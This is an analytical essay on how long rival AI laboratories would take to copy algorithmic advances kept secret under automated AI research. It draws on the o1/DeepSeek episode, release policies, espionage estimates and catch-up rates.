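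| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Know-how still moves when staff move |

Toner and colleagues found that new data might not settle which pattern is right, because each camp can explain away contrary evidence. If models are bad at some task, one side sees a lasting obstacle and the other sees poor software tools that someone will soon fix. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in the project.

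### Copying a method that leaves no trace

o1 wrote at great length, and that was a clue to how OpenAI had trained it. A method that trains the same model on half the chips would leave no such clue in the answers. Liberty gives an example from OpenAI's work on its Jalapeño chip, where Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs for parts of a language model. They ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions human experts had written. A customer would notice quicker or cheaper answers at most, and those could have many causes.

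The laboratory will probably want to sell a model built with its methods, though, and a rival can train on that model's outputs (distillation) without knowing how it was made. Small teams came close to R1 this way. Distillation gives the rival the ability of the laboratory's last model but not the cheaper training methods that produced it, so the rival would have to distil again after each release. It would gain more if the model on sale were a good researcher, because a copy might inherit some of that skill.

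Automation could also reduce the number of people who know the method. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of human researchers behind today's biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits". If AI systems matched them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Unlike human researchers, the copies couldn't leave for a competitor and take what they know with them. Toner and colleagues also expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave people less time to read them. An engineer who left might then know that training had become cheaper without knowing why.

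But agents leave written records. Their code, messages and test results are on the company's computers, where a thief or a disloyal employee could take them all at once and have another model summarise them. A laboratory also needs some people to understand its methods, if only to decide which to use in an expensive training run. Automation would probably reduce leaks through conversation and make a successful theft more valuable.

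### Many small gains, arriving quickly

The main lesson of o1 could be stated in one sentence, but automated research may produce hundreds of minor improvements. One employee of a leading company said at the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. If a laboratory found 50 improvements that each made training 2% more efficient, together they would make it about 2.7 times as efficient. An employee who took ten of them to a rival would give it a gain of only 22%.

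The rival could use any collection of similar size instead of the same 50, however, just as DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1 with different recipes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and a rival's agents can check those results just as easily. Many of these gains also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Secrecy would protect a new model architecture better, because testing one takes a lot of resources, but Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help less there.

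Speed is a separate problem for followers. Liberty examines whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to others. If the leader finds new methods faster than a rival can match the old ones, the rival is always copying outdated methods.

Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that a follower could skip the intermediate steps. In Whitfill's example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. This is a good reply to the claim that automated research guarantees a lasting lead, but it works only if OpenAI sells GPT-8 at full strength and can't stop competitors from using it for research.

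Research may also become harder as the easy discoveries run out. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen while research productivity fell across a range of industries. Progress can still speed up if more contributors work in parallel and share their results to avoid repeating work. Agents inside one company can share everything, but companies that keep secrets have to repeat each other's failures.

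### Followers with agents of their own

In early 2026 no company had a large advantage in the models it sold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that, as of March, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other on a rating based on people's votes. With a 25-point gap, voters would prefer the stronger model about 54% of the time. Several companies could therefore have used roughly comparable agents for their own research, although the rating measures general preference rather than research skill and leaves out unreleased models. The best closed model's lead over the best open one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

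More capable agents also make it more likely that a rival will find the leader's method independently. If four rivals each have a 10% chance of finding it in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If agents raise each rival's chance to 20%, the combined chance rises to 59%. This calculation assumes that the rivals' searches are unrelated, which may not be true, since companies that use the same purchased model may get the same suggestions and miss the same things.

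Liberty thinks that how well a company uses a model matters as much as the model. A company that has built its work around a slightly weaker model could gain more from it than a slower organisation gains from a stronger one. That helps some followers, but the leaders have had the most practice. RAND, a research institute that advises governments, also includes how widely AI is used in its model of competition between blocs of countries, along with how advanced each bloc's AI is and how much hardware and capital it has. In the model, the blocs converge under some conditions, and under others the gap grows until the bloc behind can't close it.

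### Experiments need chips

Ideas from agents need testing, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of chips had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

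A shortage of chips limits how far ahead the leader can get. If its agents propose ten times as many ideas but it can test only twice as many, progress may not even double. Chips used to run agents are also unavailable for experiments. But the shortage slows followers too, because they have to use chips to find out which ideas fail. The leader already knows this, and when the method is secret, its list of failures may be as valuable as the method.

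Some methods also pay off only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing used in training. With A = 10 and T = 5, capability is 25. Improving the algorithms to 100 leaves it at 25, while doubling the computing raises it to 100. A leader in this position would have to wait for more chips before its agents' discoveries were of any use. A smaller rival that stole the discoveries would gain nothing from them.

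Substantial evidence supports this dependence on scale. One cited study found that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. This may be because developers were looking for methods that suited ever larger computers. If so, a company short of chips might look for different methods.

### Three release policies

How much of this matters depends on what the leader releases. For example, a laboratory's agents might find a way to halve the cost of training, and the laboratory might use the savings to train a stronger model.

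The laboratory could release everything, publishing the method and letting anyone use its best model, including for AI research. DeepSeek came close to this with R1. Rivals would still have to build their own systems, but they could skip the search for the method and use the leader's model to help. Whitfill's fast follower would do well under this policy. The leader would keep a short head start and whatever skill it had in using its own tools.

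*Releasing products but not methods or the strongest research model.* The laboratory sells a smaller model trained with the new method, and keeps the method and the larger model for its own researchers. Rivals can see that something has improved, distil the smaller model and use it in their research, but they don't learn how the training became cheaper. OpenAI was in a similar position in September 2026. Days after it began selling Astra, it announced that a model it described as significantly more capable had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Liberty writes that by the time competitors get one generation, the leader may already be using the next.

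Several participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues described this middle course, which is probably the most attractive of the three to a company that needs to pay for chips. However, each product gives rivals a new starting point. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between companies' internal and public models as a sign of how fast capabilities are advancing, but Charnock and colleagues warn that describing how models are used internally might alert competitors to entirely new uses.

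If the laboratory releases nothing, it keeps the method and both models secret and uses them only for further research. Rivals then have no product to distil, no better agent to buy and no evidence that the advance is possible. They can catch up only through their own discoveries, a leak or theft. Google partly did this when it used AlphaEvolve for a year before announcing it, although it kept selling its Gemini models throughout.

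Total secrecy is expensive. In the fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI earns money, which buys chips, which improve the AI. A laboratory that sells nothing gives up that revenue and has to persuade investors or a government to fund it instead. Secrecy would be easiest to sustain if software improvements alone could keep AI advancing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an explosion driven by software would probably concentrate power in one country or company. One that also involved chip design and manufacturing would be spread across many countries and industries, and a laboratory could hardly hide it from its suppliers.

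Toner and colleagues describe the most extreme version of the software case, in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside it. Rivals would have no chance to copy the advances one at a time, because they would learn of them all at once.

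## How much slower would copying be?

Nobody has measured how long rivals take to copy an advance that a laboratory keeps entirely secret, because outsiders learn the dates only when the secret is out. Any estimate in months is therefore illustrative. The o1 episode is the best starting point for one, and the rest has to be guesswork.

### The age of OpenAI's advance

The first reports of Q* appeared on 22 November 2023, 295 days before OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek released its own preview 69 days after o1-preview, and R1 130 days after it. Counted from the Q* reports, those lags grow to 364 and 425 days, or about 12 and 14 months.

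The 295 days start on the day reporters published a leak, so they don't measure the true age of OpenAI's advance. The project may have been an early experiment then, far short of o1, and OpenAI's team has not said when the simple method first beat its specialised maths systems. If that happened in June 2024, OpenAI held the finished idea for about three months, and R1 arrived about seven months after that June result. The 295 days could also be too short, since the work must have existed before anyone could write to the board about it.

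OpenAI presumably also spent some of those months turning a research model into a product. A laboratory that keeps an advance internal can skip that step and benefit sooner.

### Three cases

A copying lag has four parts: learning that the advance exists, deciding to pursue it, finding the method, and building it. Secrecy lengthens the first two most, because a rival can't decide to pursue an advance it hasn't heard of. It lengthens the search for the method somewhat, by removing clues such as OpenAI's plots and sample chains of thought. It hardly affects building, except for small groups that rely on distillation.

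The effect also varies with the kind of advance, since a subtle training trick gives outsiders fewer signs than a reasoning model does. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also expect insights to differ in "shelf life", the time before the field moves on or somebody else makes the same discovery. That could be a few weeks or several years.

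Here is one possible estimate of how many months each part of the delay takes, counting from when the leader first has the advance and assuming the leader announces nothing.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a rival starts serious work | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Finding the method and building the system | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Total copying lag | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Extra time compared with an immediate release | 2 | 8 | 26 |

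The last row assumes that rivals would match a released advance in about four months, as they did with o1.

In the low case, the rival hears about the advance after 2 months, since news of Anthropic's Mythos got out within one to two months of the company having the model. The rival believes the rumour and reacts at once, as OpenAI did when it heard about the Navier–Stokes problem. It then takes 4 months to copy the advance, as DeepSeek did after o1 and again after OpenAI's olympiad result.

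*Middle case.* Rumours about Q* and Strawberry circulated for 9.7 months without a rival model appearing. If pretrained models good enough for the method existed only from 1 July 2024, the relevant period was 2.4 months. One of the 6-month figures in the table is halfway between those two numbers. The other is the four months that followed o1 plus two for a slower search. DeepSeek's first preview took 69 days with OpenAI's clues, so a search that took twice as long without them would add a little over two months.

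In the high case, the 18 months are the upper end of the range in Mansfield's survey of manufacturers, and Google did not disclose AlphaEvolve for more than a year. The 12 months for finding and building apply to an advance that requires a new and much larger pretrained model. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, developers of open-weight models took more than a year to replicate GPT-4, with Meta's Llama-3-405B. GPT-4 was on sale throughout, so finding and building could take longer than 12 months for an advance that stays internal.

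The low and high cases are not the ends of a probability range, and their parts can combine in other ways. For example, a quick leak followed by a long building phase gives 2 + 12 = 14 months. The middle case is the least reliable because both periods it averages ended when OpenAI released o1. Without that release, the wait would have been longer by an unknown amount.

### What ten months without a rival can prove

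A simple model makes that last problem exact. Suppose that all the rivals together have a constant chance of finding the method, at a rate of λ a month. The chance that none of them succeeds in T months is

e^(−λT),

and the average wait for the first success is 1/λ months. With a constant rate, the average further wait is the same however long the rivals have already been looking.

No rival showed a comparable model in the roughly ten months before o1. Setting e^(−10λ) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 0.3. At any higher rate, ten months without a success would have been less than 5% likely, so 0.3 a month is a 95% upper bound. The corresponding wait is 3.3 months. Lower rates fit the same record:

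| Rate per month | Average further wait | Chance of no success in ten months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 months | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 37% |
| 0.05 | 20 months | 61% |
| 0.02 | 50 months | 82% |

The bottom row fits best because a record without any successes always fits a lower rate better, and a rate of zero would fit perfectly. Its fit is therefore no reason to believe in a 50-month wait. If OpenAI had kept o1 internal, the ten months are compatible with rivals reaching the same advance by the end of 2024 or several years later.

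Even the 3.3-month figure is uncertain. If the method became practical only on 1 July 2024, the record covers 2.4 months, the upper bound rises to about 1.25 successes a month, and the average wait could be as short as 24 days. A rival may also have succeeded without announcing it, since it would have the same reasons for silence as the leader. One hidden success would raise the upper bound from 0.3 to about 0.47 a month and reduce the shortest plausible average wait to 2.1 months.

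The rate probably rose during 2024 as pretrained models improved, and it should rise again as rivals get research agents. Doubling the rate would halve the average wait.

### From lag to lead

Lag is measured in months, but those months are worth more when the leader is moving quickly. Suppose two laboratories start level. The leader then progresses at *m* times the normal pace because of an advance it keeps secret, and the follower progresses at *f* times the normal pace. After *t* months the gap is

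(m − f) × t

months of normal progress, meaning what a laboratory would achieve in that time without any speed-up.

| Leader's pace, *m* | Follower's pace, *f* | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 24 |

A follower with decent agents of its own halves the gap, the same reduction it would get by copying the leader twice as fast. In the bottom row, the low, middle and high copying lags would produce gaps of 12, 24 and 60 months of normal progress.

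The multiples 1.5 and 3 come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of AI development. In early 2026, its fictional American company, OpenBrain, makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. This rises to 3 times as fast in January 2027 and 4 times that spring. These are forecasts, and Anthropic found that it had no sustained twofold acceleration, which is a reason to regard 3 as a possible future value rather than a current one.

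Copying the advance does not close the gap. Suppose the follower in the bottom row gets the leader's method after 12 months and then also moves at 3 times the normal pace. The gap stays at 24 months of normal progress, so the follower needs 8 calendar months to reach the leader's present position. An outsider comparing release dates would report a lag of only 8 months.

The formula probably exaggerates the gap in one respect, because the multiple in *AI 2027* covers only better algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power. A laboratory with a multiple of 3 on algorithms and ordinary growth in computing power would progress at (3 + 1)/2, or 2 times the normal pace. Its lead over a follower at normal pace would then be 4 months of normal progress after 4 months and 12 after 12, half the figures in the bottom row. Forethought's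 *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also assumes an even split, counting data, fine-tuning and techniques like o1's as software, and describes its results as significantly influenced by guesswork.

Physical limits and diminishing returns would also cap the leader's advantage. In the scenario's example, a laboratory's agents make algorithmic progress 100 times faster than normal. If ordinary research would have reached those limits after 5 to 10 years, this laboratory would reach them after 18 to 37 days. Its lead in algorithms could never exceed 5 to 10 years of normal progress, and it would shrink from then on if a follower was still making progress. How the leader used its lead while it lasted would matter more than how long the follower took to close it.

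### Published estimates of the lag

Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in a study covering January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated its index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted the closed model as clearly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the recalculations.

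That rule favors the open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average score difference of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Any estimate of the lag depends on how an open model is matched to earlier closed ones. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so an open model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier closed one. An analyst can count from the closed model just above it, from the one just below it, or from a smooth curve through all of them. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the curve because the other two methods overestimate or underestimate the time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts from the first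 closed model that scored at least as high. By that measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, but it scored 51 on the index and the best closed model scored 60.

Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* found that they do so by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks, which would turn Epoch AI's four-month estimate into nearly eight months. Epoch AI says this may be because developers of open models tune them more aggressively for public tests.

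The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The cyber figure is near the top of the range that the UK's AISI found that summer. Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, though not at writing exploits.

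All these figures describe released models, because outside testers can score only models they can use. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, but without an overall score. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. According to Amodei, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. If a laboratory used a model internally for four months before releasing it, an open model that matched it four months after release would be eight months behind the laboratory.

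Secrecy is also only one cause of the lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, so those companies would trail even if they knew everything Anthropic knows. Rivals with similar resources are much closer. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3, 156.6 and 156.1 on Epoch AI's index, and those differences are smaller than the index's margin of error.

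### Estimates of catch-up efficiency

Researchers also measure how quickly the computing needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. The older estimate of threefold a year stops at 2023 and covers only pretraining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. For each level of ability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least computing so far. The median line gave a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

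This rate determines how long a poorer follower needs. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing, it can train an equal model once the requirement has fallen tenfold. At *g*-fold a year that takes

12 × ln(10) / ln(g) months,

which is 25 months at 3-fold and 9 months at 20-fold. Across MIRI's interval it runs from about 5 months to 40.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. A commenter on MIRI's full post found falls of 16 to 26 times plausible as a description of benchmark scores, but still thought the post overestimated real progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data instead of new algorithms. A competitor might pick up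 an algorithm in conversation, but not a large, carefully prepared dataset, though distillation can recover some of the dataset's value.

The catch-up rate is a poor guide to what would happen if advances stayed internal, because followers between 2023 and 2025 learned from published papers, open weights and other companies' outputs. If leaders stopped releasing and publishing, the requirement would presumably fall more slowly for everyone else. MIRI's data cannot separate what followers learned from those sources from what they would have discovered anyway.

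### What a takeoff scenario assumes about leaks

*AI 2027* assumes that OpenBrain's competitors are 3 to 9 months behind and that China's leading company is about six months behind, with China holding about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal for its own research, and Chinese spies inside the company follow its progress.

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) counts a laboratory's algorithmic secrets as stolen if spies obtain 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month. That is about 170 words, which an employee could memorise, whereas stealing the model itself would mean moving about 2 terabytes. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading American company had broad access to such secrets at the start of 2025. He expects around 2,000 in 2026, then 200 in 2027 as automation and security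 concerns shrink the group, and about 100 by the end of that year.

Dean assumes that about 0.5% of these people are passing information to the other side, which he compares with the rate in the Manhattan Project. If each person's chance is independent, a group of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least one spy. The chance is 63% for 200 people and 39% for 100. Automated research would therefore make leaks less likely, but not rare. Dean's rate is a guess based on one wartime project, and a foreign spy would not help an American competitor.

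If Dean is right, a state-backed follower would learn of an advance within about a month, sooner than in the low case above, and would skip most of the search for the method. It would still have to build its own version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineers to use it. A follower with a strong pretrained model and chips to spare, as DeepSeek had in January 2025, might need only weeks to build its version.
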